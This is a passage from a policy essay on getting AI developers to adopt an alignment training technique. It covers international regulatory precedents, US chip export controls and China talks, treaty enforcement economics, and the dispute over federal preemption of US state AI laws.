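| Ship safety | Inspection and detention in port | Checks on any model offered in a member's market |
| Aviation | No new routes for countries that fail an assessment | No access to members' cloud services without adequate supervision |
| Ozone | Trade ban, with money and extra time for poorer members | No advanced chips for non-members, and free use of the technique |

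These cases show that a few large markets can spread a safety method before every country agrees to it. They are weaker evidence that countries can enforce a method whose use is hard to observe. A port inspector can count lifeboats, and scientists detected illegal production of an ozone-depleting gas, much of it in eastern China, by measuring the air. An AI model gives off no such trace, and copying its weights is far easier than smuggling refrigerators.

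### China, chips and a possible treaty

Chinese developers bear some regulatory costs too. Besides its Interim Measures, China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. But neither rule requires alignment training.

After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel, and wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Incident reports could help both countries learn which failures are common, but neither the talks nor the channel commits them to any training method.

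Export controls are a way of affording caution. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong controls on AI chips, together with very good protection for model weights, could let the United States regulate its own developers without fear of rivals, at least in the short term. Gan's simplest formula gives a rough idea of how much time this would buy. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

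months, where $G$ is the gap, $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research and $\delta$ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. Starting from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, halving $a$ extends the catch-up time to about 16 months. Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so halving it would mean cutting the follower's research computing by three quarters. Halving the rate of copying would also extend the time to about 16 months, which makes stolen secrets as serious a concern as smuggled chips.

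American policy has changed too often to guarantee even that. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. On 16 November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Some members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Export controls also hurt harmless users and encourage China to build its own chips, so they are better used to gain time for an agreement than to replace one.

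A treaty requiring an alignment technique would need at least the following:

1. **A published technique** that both sides accept as effective on their own models. Neither country should have to buy it from the other.
2. **Inspections** that can confirm its use without exposing the rest of the training run. Most of the necessary tools are still in research.
3. **A credible response to cheating.** In the two-country example, a country that secretly skips the technique saves $200 million if nobody notices. If it is caught and the other country abandons the technique too, it ends up $500 million worse off than if it had complied. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time exceeds 29%.
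4. **Quick amendments.** Changes to the ship safety convention take effect by a set date unless enough members object, so nobody has to ratify them one by one.
5. **Terms for outsiders**, such as access to chips and markets.

Gan calculates that a similar chance of detection, 32%, would be enough to deter cheating on an agreement to pause AI development. That is encouraging, because inspectors wouldn't have to be nearly perfect. But it would deter only a government that weighs the risks this way, and a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to police over time, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheated could catch up faster. In the main example, cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. A follower with as much computing power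 as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so export controls could make an agreement easier to enforce.

### The same dispute inside the United States

American states also compete for AI companies, and the federal government has argued that their laws weaken the country against China. It proposes preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The White House says that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

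Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding can still discourage a state from passing one.

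The main federal proposal has changed twice since June 2026. The versions would affect a state law requiring an alignment technique quite differently:

| Version | State laws it would displace | Likely effect on a state technique mandate |
|---|---|---|
| June draft, the Great American AI Act | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Blocked |
| July bill, the FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Might survive, but without a state audit to check it |
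| November outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Survives if it is more protective |

The June wording comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The November version would make federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed.

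Industry groups say that companies need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumed. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since the three state frontier laws are so similar.

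State lawmakers answer that they acted because Congress didn't. In June, 203 of them from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so many state laws.

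A large state acting alone could regulate developers based elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A similar law could cover any model sold in California, wherever it was trained, so a developer that wanted Californian customers couldn't avoid the law by moving to Texas. The law would have much less effect on a model that a company trained and used entirely in another state.

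Industry's argument is stronger for a technique mandate than for the current laws. A developer can write almost the same framework for three states, but those states could require three different techniques. If each technique cost $500 million and all prevented the same $1 billion of harm, a developer would spend $1.5 billion for a benefit of $1 billion. A federal law that named a default technique should therefore override state requirements to use conflicting techniques, while letting states enforce the federal rule and demand fuller reports. It shouldn't override any state requirement until the federal duty is in force, because developers could otherwise spend years with no duty at either level. Fiefia and the privacy group's director both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, so for now any American mandate is more likely to start in a state.
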